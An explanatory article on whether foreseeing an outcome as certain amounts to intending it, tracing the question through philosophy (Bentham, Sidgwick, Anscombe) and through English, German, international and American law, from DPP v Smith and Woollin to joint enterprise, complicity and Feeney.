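# Whether foreseeing an outcome suffices for intending it, in law and the philosophy of action

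## What is the difference between foreseeing an outcome and intending it?

In the ordinary sense, intending an outcome means acting in order to bring it about, while foreseeing it means believing, when acting, that it will or may follow. The two usually occur together, because people who aim at something normally expect some chance of getting it, but not always. A patient who starts chemotherapy may be sure that she will lose her hair, but she does not start it in order to lose her hair. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century over whether someone in her position still intends the loss. In criminal law, the answer can affect which crime a killer has committed. In England and Wales, an unlawful killing is murder, with a mandatory life sentence, if the killer intended death or grievous bodily harm, whereas a killer who merely knew of a risk is normally guilty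 of manslaughter.

The standard test case is a man who blows up an aircraft in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo, certain that the crew will die. He has nothing against them and would collect the money even if they survived. Does he intend to kill them? The example comes from the English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who used it in *The Mental Element in Crime* (1965) and traced its later history in a footnote to *Oblique Intention* (1987). The Law Commission, the statutory body that proposes law reform for England and Wales, used it in a report without naming him, and Lord Hailsham took it from that report for his judgment in *Hyam*, a murder appeal that the House of Lords decided in 1974. *A New Homicide Act for England and Wales?* (2005), a Law Commission consultation paper on murder, calls it "the classic example".

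Philosophers more often discuss a pair of wartime pilots. The terror bomber attacks a residential district because he expects civilian deaths to break the enemy's morale. The factory bomber attacks a munitions works, knowing the blast will kill the civilians living beside it. Suppose the two pilots drop the same bombs, kill the same number of people and are equally sure beforehand that they will do so. Any difference between them must then be in something other than what they foresee.

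### Ends, means and side effects

The difference lies in the role the deaths play in each man's plan. An end is what the agent acts for. A means is something he brings about because he expects it to lead to the end. A side effect is an outcome of the action that is neither. For the terror bomber, the deaths are a means to breaking morale and so to victory, while for the factory bomber they are a side effect of destroying the factory. The aircraft bomber's end is the insurance money, and his means is destroying the cargo. The crew's deaths are a side effect, however closely they follow the explosion.

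A rough way to tell whether an outcome is intended or only foreseen is to ask whether the plan would still work without it. If the civilians in both target areas had left the night before, the factory bomber's plan would still have succeeded, but the terror bomber's would have failed.

A person's feelings about an outcome are a poor guide to whether he intended it. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Intention* (2004), an online introduction for law students, describes a kidnapper who executes one of his two hostages because he believes that nothing else will make their employer pay a ransom. He regrets the death, but it is still his means of getting the ransom. In a companion case, a man blows up a bridge knowing that a woman is standing on it right over the bomb. He also regrets her death, and had hoped that by some miracle she would live. That hope is consistent with his plan, whereas the kidnapper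 could not hope for his hostage's survival without hoping that his own plan would fail. So the aircraft bomber's indifference to the crew doesn't matter in the example, because their deaths would stand in the same relation to his plan even if he sincerely grieved for them.

The usual names for this contrast, direct and oblique intention, come from Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For Bentham, a consequence is *directly* intentional when the prospect of producing it was "one of the links in the chain of causes" that led the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional when the person foresaw it as likely but that prospect was not a link in the chain. A directly intentional consequence is *ultimately* intentional if it is the last link, the person's end, and *mediately* intentional if the person wanted it only as a means to something further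 along the chain.

Bentham illustrated his scheme with the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot with an arrow on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought of hitting the king, or thought there was no danger of it, the killing was unintentional. If he shot out of hatred, the death was ultimately intentional, and if he shot in order to rob the body, it was mediately intentional. If he aimed at the stag, saw that he was as likely to kill the king as to hit the stag, and shot anyway with no wish to kill him, Bentham called the killing intentional, "but obliquely so".

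Modern lawyers still use Bentham's term "oblique intention", but it now usually means foreseeing an outcome as virtually certain without aiming at it. Foreseeing an even chance of killing the king would fall far short of that. Williams, who did more than anyone to keep the term in use, thought later writers were right to reject Bentham's "likely" as too wide.

### How sure the agent was

Criminal lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires, over and above the forbidden conduct, *mens rea*, and they grade it. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal codes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, has three grades that involve foresight or aim:

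- Purpose: the person aims at the result.
- Knowledge: the person is practically certain of the result.
- Recklessness: the person consciously takes an unjustified risk of the result.

Negligence comes below these. A person is negligent if he fails to notice a risk that he ought to have noticed, so he can be negligent without foreseeing anything.

On this scale the aircraft bomber kills knowingly, and an American lawyer can say so without deciding whether he also kills intentionally. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026), by contrast, lists the fault elements, from most to least culpable, as intention, recklessness and negligence, with no separate category for knowledge. An English lawyer therefore has to class the bomber either as an intentional killer or with people who, in the Law Commission's account of reckless manslaughter, were aware of a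 risk and "unreasonably ran that risk". That is probably one reason why the argument over the meaning of "intention" has lasted so long in England.

German lawyers, as the Law Commission explained in 2005, recognise three grades of intent. The highest is purpose. The next is knowledge, as when a man burns down his farm for the insurance, certain that his paralysed grandmother upstairs will die, though he is fond of her and sorry about it. The lowest, *dolus eventualis*, covers robbers who strangle a man with a belt to subdue him, realising that he could die and accepting that possibility. An English lawyer would hesitate to call that same state of mind an intention to kill.

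Foresight comes in degrees, and writers on intention need at least four: an outcome may seem possible, probable, virtually certain or certain. A reveller who fires a gun into the air on New Year's Eve foresees a death as merely possible, because he knows there is a small risk that the bullet will kill someone. A virtually certain outcome is one that will follow unless something unforeseen intervenes. Williams preferred "virtually certain" to "overwhelming probability" because it starts from the clear idea of certainty and weakens it only slightly. He applied the phrase strictly. If a robber thought there was an appreciable possibility that a police officer he endangered would jump clear, Williams would have called the robber extremely reckless but denied that he intended the officer's death.

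A variant of the aircraft case shows that whether someone intends an outcome does not depend only on its probability. Suppose that the bomb is a type that fails half the time. The bomber now thinks the crew has an even chance of surviving, roughly the chance that Tyrrel gave the king. The Law Commission observed that everyone seems to agree that this bomber should still count as intending to kill. His case differs from Tyrrel's because the crew is certain to die if his plan succeeds, whereas the king would have lived if Tyrrel's arrow had hit the stag.

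The remaining degree is certainty that exists only across many acts. Suppose each of a railway company's runs has a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody. Over ten million runs the company should expect about ten deaths, and if the risks are independent, the chance of no fatal run is about one in 22,000. Its managers can be as sure that the railway will kill someone as the aircraft bomber is that he will. But there is no particular run that they think is even likely to kill someone, and no particular person who they know will be killed. This is statistical knowledge, which people who run large enterprises ordinarily have.

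### Meaning, evidence and blame

Arguments about these cases tend to slide between three separate questions.

One question is whether foresight is a *kind* of intention, which depends on what the word "intention" covers, or ought to cover in law. If it is, a court that has established the bomber's certainty about the crew has nothing further to find out about his intention. Williams took this position on known certainties, writing that it was a case "not of x establishing y but of x being y".

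Another question is whether foresight is *evidence* of intention. On this approach, intention is a separate fact about the person, which a jury may infer from what he foresaw. In *Moloney*, a murder appeal of 1985, Lord Hailsham denied that foresight was the same thing as intention but allowed that it might give rise to an irresistible inference of it. Williams complained that this was hard to reconcile with Hailsham's own treatment of the aircraft bomber in *Hyam*, and the example supports him. The Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) describes a case in which someone pushes another person off a high cliff. If nothing else explains the push, the pusher's certainty that the fall will kill is strong evidence that he was trying to kill. The aircraft bomber is just as certain, but his certainty is no evidence that he was aiming at the crew, because the insurance policy already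 explains everything he did. So anyone who says that he intended their deaths must be making a claim about what intention is.

The two questions are easy to confuse even in careful drafting. In 2006 the Law Commission proposed that a jury "may" find intention where the defendant thought the result virtually certain. The Commission now records the criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth's objection that the proposal did not make clear whether such foresight was a type of intention or a separate category of fault.

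A third question is whether a person who knowingly causes a harm deserves the same condemnation as one who aims at it. The answer does not follow from an answer to either of the other two. Victor Tadros, another critic of the 2006 proposal, wanted the law to define intention narrowly and then name other states of mind that suffice for murder. A court could then convict the aircraft bomber of murder without pretending that he meant to kill. Nor does a person always deserve blame for a harm he was certain he would cause. Lord Goff, a senior judge, once described to the House of Lords a father trapped by fire in an attic with his two small daughters. They are too frightened to jump, so he throws one of them to the crowd below and leaps with the other in his arms. The girl he threw dies. Suppose he was certain that the fall would seriously injure her. He then foresaw that injury as surely as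 the aircraft bomber foresaw the deaths, but hardly anyone would blame him for it.

### The broad view and the narrow view

On the broad view, an agent who foresees an outcome as certain thereby intends it. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held a version of this view. Williams defended it for legal purposes, holding that the legal meaning of "intention" should stay close to the ordinary one but need not always be identical to it. He limited the view to outcomes that people could avoid by acting differently. For example, a hospital patient who learns that his child is being neglected at home, and who can do nothing about it, does not intentionally neglect the child.

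On the narrow view, people intend only their ends and means, not side effects, however certain those are. Elizabeth Anscombe is its most influential supporter in the philosophy of action, and the legal philosopher John Finnis has proposed a definition of murder based on it. R. A. Duff also argued for a narrow definition, but allowed that a side effect might be part of the agent's "intentional action", though not of his "intended action". Williams thought this distinction too fine for use in court, since neither judge nor jury would see a difference between killing someone intentionally and killing by an act intended to kill.

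On both the broad and the narrow view, the terror bomber intends to kill. On the broad view, so do the pilot who bombs a munitions factory and the fraudster who destroys an aircraft for money. On the narrow view, neither of them does, so an intention to kill does not distinguish the fraudster from the pilot.

Many people would sort the three differently again, readily calling the aircraft bomber a murderer but hesitating over the factory bomber, at least if his war was just and the factory mattered. Neither view by itself separates these two cases. Someone who holds the broad view and wants to acquit the factory bomber needs a justification for intentional killing, such as necessity or the laws of war. Someone who holds the narrow view and wants to convict the aircraft bomber of murder needs a ground other than intention, and Duff accordingly proposed adding a new mental element to the crime.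 The principle of double effect holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause it as an end or a means. Its supporters accept the narrow view's distinction but also require a sufficiently weighty reason for causing the harm, and an insurance payout is not such a reason.

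## When do courts treat foresight as intention?

Parliament has never defined intention for the English law of murder, so judges have decided case by case how much foresight is enough. Between 1960 and 1998 they narrowed the rule considerably. At first, a defendant could be guilty of murder because a reasonable person would have foreseen death or serious injury, even if he had foreseen neither himself. Now, jurors who do not think he was aiming at either can convict him only if he knew that one or the other was virtually certain. Lawyers still disagree about whether jurors who are sure he knew this *must* find that he intended it.

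### From *Smith* to *Woollin*

Lord Steyn retold most of this history in his leading speech in *R v Woollin* (1998), a decision of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. He conceded that none of the earlier decisions had settled the law satisfactorily. He began with *DPP v Smith*, which the Lords decided in 1960. Smith was driving a car with stolen goods in it when a police constable tried to stop him. The constable clung to the car as Smith drove off, fell into the path of oncoming traffic and died. Smith said he had only wanted to shake the constable off. The Lords held that he was guilty of murder if death or serious injury was a likely result and a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen it. A jury could therefore convict a man of murder without deciding what he had actually foreseen.

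Critics attacked this part of the ruling so widely that Parliament reversed it. Under section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, jurors must decide from all the evidence whether a person foresaw or intended a result. They do not have to conclude that he did merely because the result was the natural and probable consequence of his actions.

Section 8 did not say how likely the defendant himself must have thought the result was. In 1972 Pearl Hyam poured petrol through the letterbox of a house belonging to a woman she saw as a rival in love, and set it alight. Two of the woman's children died. Hyam said she had only meant to frighten their mother. The trial judge told the jury to convict her of murder if she knew it was highly probable that she would cause death or serious injury, and in 1974 the Lords upheld the conviction by three votes to two. The three judges in the majority disagreed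 on the test. One required foresight of a high probability, another of a probability, and the third of a serious risk. Under the lowest of these thresholds, much of what lawyers usually class as recklessness would have been enough for murder.

The Lords narrowed the test in *Moloney* (1985). Moloney had been drinking with his stepfather when the two held a contest to see who could load and fire a shotgun faster. Moloney shot his stepfather dead, and said that he had pulled the trigger without aiming. The trial judge told the jury that a man intends whatever he foresees will probably happen. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Bridge said that jurors could use foresight only as evidence of intention, and that it would suffice only if the defendant thought the probability of the outcome "little short of overwhelming".

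Lord Bridge illustrated this with a fugitive who boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester. The man boards only to escape his pursuers, and Manchester is the last place he wants to be. Lord Bridge says he clearly intends to go there. The example fits badly with the principle, because the man would escape just as well if the plane went to Luton, so his knowledge of the destination is no evidence that he is aiming at Manchester. If he does intend to go there, it can only be because knowing the plane's destination is enough for intending to reach it.

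Lord Bridge also suggested that juries ask whether death or serious injury was a natural consequence of the defendant's act, and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. He did not mention probability, and the omission caused trouble within a year. Hancock and Shankland, two miners on strike, pushed a concrete block off a bridge onto a road along which a taxi was taking another miner to work. The block killed the taxi driver. They said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the working miner. The jury answered Lord Bridge's questions and convicted them of murder, but the Court of Appeal substituted manslaughter, and in 1986 the Lords agreed. Lord Scarman explained that the more probable a result is, the more likely it is that the defendant foresaw it and, if he foresaw it, that he intended it. He declined to name a level of probability, so trial judges had no clear answer for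 jurors who wanted to know whether foreseeing a "substantial risk" was enough.

In *Nedrick*, which the Court of Appeal decided later the same year, the defendant had poured paraffin through the front door of a house and lit it, and a child died in the fire. The facts were nearly the same as in *Hyam*, and the trial judge had again spoken of high probability, but this time the appeal succeeded. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, wrote a model direction for the rare cases in which a judge cannot simply ask jurors whether the defendant intended to kill or to do serious harm. Under this direction, jurors may not "infer the necessary intention" without being sure that the defendant's actions were virtually certain to kill or seriously injure someone, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that he realised this.

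Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure his son, and his defence was that he had not thought about the consequences. The trial judge first told the jurors that they could not infer an intention to do serious harm unless such harm was virtually certain and Woollin appreciated that. The next day he told them that they could convict of murder if Woollin must have realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him. The House of Lords substituted a manslaughter conviction because the second direction had "blurred the line between intention and recklessness".

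The Court of Appeal had upheld Woollin's conviction, reasoning that a judge needs to mention virtual certainty only when the sole evidence of intention is the defendant's act and its consequences. Lord Steyn rejected that limit because it would make the required state of mind depend on what other evidence was available and whether the jury believed it. He also rejected the prosecution's argument that *Nedrick* conflicted with section 8 by stopping jurors from considering all the evidence. He said they could still consider all of it, and that Lord Lane had merely explained which state of mind they were looking for.

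Lord Steyn accepted that the test lets some very dangerous people escape a murder conviction. For instance, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn thought this tolerable because the terrorist would still be guilty of manslaughter, for which a judge can impose a life sentence.

### A definition or a piece of evidence?

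Lord Steyn kept the core of Lord Lane's direction but changed one word, so that jurors now "find" the necessary intention rather than "infer" it. He took the suggestion from the academic lawyers Glanville Williams, J. C. Smith and Andrew Ashworth, who had complained that "infer" made the direction less clear.

The choice between "infer" and "find" matters because inferring means reasoning from one fact to another. A juror who has to infer intention from foresight will naturally look for some further fact, presumably an aim, even in a case like Woollin's where the prosecution admits that there was none. A juror who has to find intention can treat the defendant's knowledge as the intention itself. Lord Steyn seems to have understood the direction in this second way, since he described its effect as being that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which is the broad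 view with virtual certainty in place of certainty.

However, he left the direction in its negative form. Jurors may not find intention *unless* they are sure that the defendant foresaw a virtual certainty. Where the defendant did not aim to kill or injure, this wording makes such foresight necessary but does not make it sufficient, just as a rule that nobody may vote unless they are eighteen does not oblige every adult to vote. If *Woollin* defines intention, a judge can tell jurors that they must find it once they are sure the defendant had this foresight. If it only limits the evidence from which they may find intention, they remain free to acquit him of murder.

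The Court of Appeal's civil judges faced this problem in 2000, when surgeons wanted to separate conjoined twins, known in court as Jodie and Mary. Both girls would soon die if the surgeons did nothing. The operation would probably save Jodie but would certainly kill Mary, who depended on her sister's heart and lungs. Two of the three judges took *Woollin* as a definition of intention and concluded that the surgeons would intend to kill Mary. They could therefore authorise the operation only by finding that the killing would be justified. The third judge, Robert Walker, denied that the surgeons would have a murderous intention, since Mary's death would not be their purpose.

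The criminal judges took the other side in *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003). LCCSA's *R v (1) Darren John Matthews (2) Brian Dean Alleyne* (2003), a digest from an association of London criminal solicitors, records the facts. A group of young men robbed someone outside a club and took his bank card, but could not use it to get money. They later came across him trying to flag down a car for help, forced him into their own car, and threw him off a bridge into a wide river. He could not swim, and one of the group testified that the victim had told them so. The trial judge told the jury that if the defendants appreciated that death was virtually certain, this would *prove* that they intended to kill. The Court of Appeal held that this went too far, because the law had "not yet reached a definition of intent" in those terms. But it upheld the convictions. If the attackers knew that their victim was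 virtually certain to drown and did not intend to save him, the court could not see how any jury would fail to find that they intended his death. The court added that once the law required foresight of virtual certainty, there was "very little to choose" between a rule of evidence and a rule of substantive law.

That last remark is true of the facts in *Matthews* but not of every case. The prosecution argued that the attackers drowned their victim to stop him from identifying them. If so, his death was a means to their end, and their certainty that he would drown was good evidence that they aimed to kill him. Mary's surgeons were just as certain that she would die, but nobody could have inferred from this that they were trying to kill her. In a case like theirs, or the aircraft bomber's, the choice between the two rules matters a great deal, because a jury looking for an aim to kill will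 not find one.

In practice, English law now seems to fall between the two. The Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025) explains that it is "open to the jury" to find the necessary intention even when the defendant did not intend the result in the ordinary sense of the word. So jurors may count knowledge as intention but don't have to, and when they do, they are not really inferring a hidden aim. Ashworth and Tadros object that nobody has told jurors when they should decline to count it. The Law Commission accepted in 2006 that this discretion was "the price of avoiding complexity". It might protect the father who throws his daughter from a burning attic, but it might also let two juries reach opposite verdicts on identical facts.

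### Attempts to write a definition

The Law Commission has tried several times to replace the judges' test with a statute. In 1978 it proposed that a person intends a result if he actually intends it or has "no substantial doubt" that his conduct will bring it about. Its 1989 draft Criminal Code counted a result as intended if the person acts to bring it about or knows that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Both formulas would have made such foresight a kind of intention and left the jury no discretion.

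The *Woollin* test has a gap that a 1993 draft addressed. Someone who plants a bomb to destroy an aircraft in flight, knowing that the device fails half the time, does not foresee the crew's deaths as virtually certain, so on the wording of the test a jury could not find that he intended them. Under the 1993 draft, a person would also intend a result that he knew would occur in the ordinary course of events *if he succeeded* in causing some other result that he was aiming for. The bomber would therefore intend the deaths even if he thought the bomb had a one in ten chance of working, because he knows the crew would die if it destroyed the aircraft.

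The Commission's 2006 draft was closer to the judges' version, since it let jurors decide whether to find intention from foresight of a virtual certainty, and only where the judge thought that justice might otherwise not be done. Unlike Lord Lane's direction, it required only that the defendant thought the result virtually certain, not that it was virtually certain in fact. Suppose a man pushes someone off a bridge, wrongly believing that nobody could survive the fall, and the victim dies through bad luck. The 2006 draft would allow a jury to find that he intended the death, but *Nedrick* and *Woollin*, read literally, would not. The government declined to implement the Commission's proposals on homicide offences, saying in 2011 that the time was not right for such a substantial reform.

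In December 2024 the Ministry of Justice asked the Law Commission to look at homicide again. In August 2025 the Commission issued a call for evidence, which invited views on whether a statute should define intention and, if so, how. *Law of homicide* (Law Commission, 2026) outlines the consultation that followed, which ran from 17 June to 30 September 2026. The Commission provisionally proposes to split murder into first-degree murder, which would require an intention to kill and carry the mandatory life sentence, and second-degree murder, which would require an intention to cause serious injury and carry a maximum sentence of life. It expects to publish its final report in 2028, and the government will then decide whether to act on it.

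If Parliament adopts this structure, exactly what a defendant foresaw will matter more. At present a judge can refer to "death or serious bodily harm" without separating the two, because an intention to cause either makes a killing murder. As the Law Commission notes, jurors do not reveal which intention they found. Under the proposals, they would have to decide whether the defendant intended to cause death. If the courts kept the virtual certainty test, knowing that a victim would almost certainly die could lead to a conviction for first-degree murder, while knowing only that he would almost certainly suffer serious injury could lead to one for second-degree murder. In Woollin, the prosecution alleged only an intention to cause serious harm, so a jury applying the proposals could have convicted him of second-degree murder at most.

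### Crimes committed together

For about thirty years, English courts applied a much lower threshold for murder to accomplices than to killers. A killer had to intend death or serious injury. The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and territories, laid down the rule for accomplices in *Chan Wing-Siu* (1985), a case from Hong Kong. When two people set out to commit a burglary and one murdered the householder, the other was also guilty of murder if he had foreseen that his companion *might* kill with the intent required for murder and carried on with the burglary anyway. As the UK Supreme Court later summarised the rule, his foresight and continued participation were enough "whether or not he intended it".

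The Supreme Court abolished this rule in *Jogee* (2016). Jogee had encouraged his friend Mohammed Hirsi, who stabbed a man to death. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he had realised that Hirsi might use the knife with intent to cause serious harm. The UK Supreme Court (2016) held unanimously that the law had taken "a wrong turning" in *Chan Wing-Siu*. An accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and foresight is "simply evidence (albeit sometimes strong evidence)" of that intent. The intent can be conditional, as when bank robbers agree to shoot an employee if necessary. At a retrial, a jury acquitted Jogee of murder and convicted him of manslaughter.

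The Supreme Court thus clearly answered the question *Woollin* had left in doubt, but only for accomplices. It did not say how much an accomplice must foresee before a jury may infer his intention. David Ormerod and Karl Laird, whose criticism the Law Commission reports, worry that jurors will infer it too readily from some "middling" degree of foresight. Jurors could then convict an accomplice who thought a killing fairly likely, even though the same degree of foresight would not be enough to convict the killer. Beatrice Krebs also objects that a jury can treat a person's presence at the scene as encouragement and then infer his intention from what he knew, which comes close to restoring the old rule.

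Judges can still make mistakes about the intention an accomplice needs. *Anton Bastian v The King* (2024) came to the Privy Council from The Bahamas, where the common law had apparently never treated an accomplice's foresight as a substitute for intention. *The need for intention in the common law of joint enterprise liability* (2024) reports that the trial judge nevertheless made several such mistakes, and that the convictions were unsafe. One ground of appeal concerned the intention for armed robbery as well as for murder.

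### Systems that define knowledge

Most criminal codes define when foresight counts as intention, a question English judges have left to juries, but the codes set very different thresholds. Under section 12 of the Bahamian Penal Code, a person who acts believing that he will *probably* cause an event intends it, even if causing it is not his purpose. On its face, this is close to the widest reading of *Hyam*. In *James Miller v The King* (2023), a Privy Council case about a bank robber who had fired a shotgun at a police officer, Lord Turnbull observed that the section "does not sit at all comfortably" with *Nedrick* and *Woollin*. Bahamian judges have read it narrowly. In an earlier case, Justice Newman suggested that jurors could be sure of the necessary belief if the defendant foresaw the event as "something like a virtual certainty".

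Germany's criminal code requires intent (*Vorsatz*) for most crimes but does not define it, so the courts developed the three grades themselves. The lowest, *dolus eventualis*, is normally enough for an intentional killing. It can be difficult to distinguish a person who accepts a possible death from one who sees the danger but trusts that it will not happen, and who is therefore only negligent. The Federal Court of Justice had to make this distinction after an illegal street race in Berlin in 2016, in which a driver ran a series of red lights and killed a man in another car. In 2018 the court overturned the first murder verdict, partly because the trial judges had found that the driver formed his intent when he could no longer avoid the crash. After a retrial, it upheld his murder conviction in 2020. Some provisions require a higher grade of intent. For example, a person who inflicts certain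 permanent injuries, such as blindness, faces a higher minimum sentence if he caused them purposely or knowingly.

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute of 1998, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a person is liable only if he acts with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", almost the same phrase as in the English draft code of 1989. An early decision by the court's pre-trial judges suggested that *dolus eventualis* was also enough. Later decisions rejected this, and the Appeals Chamber confirmed in 2014, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, that the standard is virtual certainty. Some crimes also require an aim. Someone who knows that his acts will help to destroy an ethnic group does not commit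 genocide himself unless he also acts with the intent to destroy it, in whole or in part.

American criminal lawyers can often avoid the question, because under the Model Penal Code either purpose or knowledge is enough for murder. Jurors in states that follow the Code therefore do not need the discretion that English jurors have. Like Parliament in 1967, the US Supreme Court has stopped courts from presuming a mental state from the act alone. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), it held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts.

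In American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, "intent" can mean either purpose or knowledge. In the leading case, *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair just as an elderly woman was about to sit on it, and she fell and broke her hip. The trial judge found that the boy had not meant to hurt her or play a trick on her. The Supreme Court of Washington sent the case back because he would still be liable for battery if he knew "with substantial certainty" that she would try to sit where the chair had been. The trial judge then found that he did know, and awarded her $11,000.

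The American Law Institute, which also wrote the Model Penal Code, adopted the same approach in its Restatements, influential summaries of the common law. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a person intends a consequence if he desires to cause it or believes that it is substantially certain to result. The third Restatement keeps both tests but lists them separately, as purpose and knowledge. Applied literally, the knowledge test would make every railway or factory owner with good accident statistics an intentional wrongdoer. The third Restatement therefore suggests limiting it to people who know that they will harm a particular victim, or someone within a small class of potential victims in a localised area. Statistical knowledge that deaths will occur would then not count as intent, even if the deaths were certain.

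### Where knowing is not enough

Some kinds of legal responsibility require proof of an aim, and even complete certainty about the outcome is not enough. Complicity is the clearest criminal example. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is an accomplice only if he helps "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence. A shopkeeper who sells a customer a crowbar, knowing that he will use it for a burglary, is not an accomplice if he wants only the money from the sale. An early draft of the Code would have covered people who knowingly gave substantial help, but the American Law Institute's members rejected it. Article 25 of the Rome Statute likewise holds a person responsible for aiding a crime only if he acts for the purpose of facilitating it.

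The federal judge Learned Hand gave the classic statement of this position in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni sold counterfeit notes to a man who resold them to someone else, and he knew that a later buyer might well try to pass them. Hand held that this did not make him an accomplice to the last buyer's possession of the notes, because an accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". The US Supreme Court relied on the same principle in June 2025, when it unanimously threw out Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers. Mexico alleged that the companies kept supplying dealers while knowing that some of them sold guns illegally to traffickers. Justice Kagan wrote that this was not enough for aiding and abetting, since Mexico had not plausibly shown that the companies joined in the unlawful sales and sought to make them succeed.

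One reason for the higher demand is that people who sell ordinary goods and services would otherwise have to police their customers. A petrol station or a telephone company can be sure that some of its customers are criminals, and occasionally will know which ones. Another reason is that the person who commits the crime chooses to do so, which leaves the supplier further from the harm than a man who plants a bomb. These reasons are stronger for a telephone company than for someone who sells a gun to a customer who has just said whom he will shoot. In an English case of 1958, Justice Devlin said that such a seller could be an accomplice to murder even if he cared only about his profit. Some legislatures have compromised by creating separate offences. New York has a crime of "criminal facilitation", which normally carries a lower penalty than the crime that was assisted. England's Serious Crime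 Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime that one believes will be committed. The Law Commission notes that judges and scholars have complained that the Act is extremely hard to interpret.

Treason also requires an aim. The US Constitution limits it to waging war against the United States or adhering to its enemies, "giving them Aid and Comfort". In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court said that people who strike in a defence plant or make speeches against the government may help the enemy, but commit no treason if they have no intent to betray. Many of them presumably know that they are helping. If knowledge were enough, the government could prosecute wartime dissent as treason. The framers defined the crime narrowly to prevent such abuses. *Haupt v. United States* (1947) is a harder case. Hans Haupt sheltered his son, a German saboteur, and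 helped him buy a car and look for a job in a factory that made parts for bombsights. The judge told the jurors to acquit Haupt if he had acted only out of parental concern, with no intention of helping Germany. They convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

England's Court of Criminal Appeal drew a similar line for a lesser wartime offence in *R v Steane* (1947). Steane, a British actor living in Germany, had read the news on German radio after the authorities threatened him and his family. The crime was doing an act likely to assist the enemy "with intent to assist the enemy". The court quashed his conviction because jurors could have concluded that he meant only to save his wife and children. If foreseeing a virtually certain result always amounted to intending it, his fear for his family would have explained why he helped the enemy, but would not have shown that he lacked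 the intention to do so. The decision is easier to reconcile with *Woollin* if "intent" can mean different things in different crimes, as Lord Steyn allowed. Many lawyers think the court should instead have acquitted Steane on the ground of duress.

The best-known American constitutional case requiring an aim, and not just foresight, is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute preference over other qualified applicants for civil service jobs, and more than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, came second in one examination but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. She argued that the legislature must have intended to exclude women, since the law would obviously do so. The Supreme Court rejected her claim by seven votes to two. Justice Stewart wrote that discriminatory purpose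 means more than "intent as awareness of consequences", and that the legislature must have chosen its policy at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its effect on women.

Stewart accepted that the inevitability of that effect could support a strong inference that the legislators wanted it. But such an inference was "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and he thought the history of the law was evidence against that conclusion. Legislators had wanted to help veterans, some of whom were women, and the policy also disadvantaged many men.

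The main argument for this rule is that almost every law burdens some group more than others, and legislators usually know it. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which concerned a police entrance test that Black applicants failed more often than white ones, the Court warned that a rule based on effects alone could invalidate a whole range of tax, welfare and licensing laws. Justice Marshall, who dissented in *Feeney*, answered that purposes are hard to prove and that legislators rarely have just one. Where a law predictably burdened a disadvantaged group much more than others, he would have made the state prove that sex had played no part in its choice. Congress and the courts have set a stricter rule for employers. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if it didn't aim to exclude them, unless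 it can justify the practice as a business necessity. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the enforcement of such rules a low priority. Workers can still sue under Title VII, but federal agencies are now more likely to pursue a case if they can prove that the employer meant to discriminate.

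## What does it take to intend something?

Courts have disagreed about foresight partly because nobody has settled what an intention is. People use the word in at least three ways. To adapt an example from Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), a woman may intend to go to Glasgow tomorrow before doing anything about it. She may then buy a ticket intentionally, and travel there with the intention of visiting her aunt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main task of the philosophy of intention is to explain what unites these uses. Henry Sidgwick approached intention by asking what people must answer for, Elizabeth Anscombe by asking what makes an action intentional, and Michael Bratman by asking what people do when they make plans.

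### Sidgwick's definition

Bentham classed obliquely intentional consequences as intentional, and his follower John Austin took much the same view in lectures on jurisprudence in 1828. The best-known version is in Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1874), which recommends that "intention", in exact moral or legal discussion, should cover "all the consequences of an act that are foreseen as certain or probable".

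Sidgwick counted foreseen consequences as intended because, he argued, people cannot escape responsibility for a bad consequence they foresaw by pleading that they didn't want it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. He thought that people clearly choose the unwanted effects that come with the results they want. The aircraft bomber could have spared the crew by leaving the aircraft alone. He preferred a course of action that included their deaths, so in Sidgwick's view he intended them.

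Sidgwick conceded that he was departing from ordinary usage, since people who speak of the intention of an act usually have desired consequences in mind. But he wanted to separate intention from motive, because one can be good when the other is bad. A man who lies under oath to save a parent's life has a good motive, but his intention may still be wrong.

The word "probable" is the weakest part of Sidgwick's definition. A surgeon may know that an operation will probably kill her patient, but perform it because he has no other chance of survival. In *Hyam*, as Duff reports, Lord Hailsham thought it absurd to say that such a surgeon intends to kill her patient. Sidgwick's wording implies that she does, even though she is trying to prevent his death. A broad view limited to outcomes foreseen as certain avoids this problem, because a surgeon who was certain that the operation would kill her patient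 could not be performing it to save his life.

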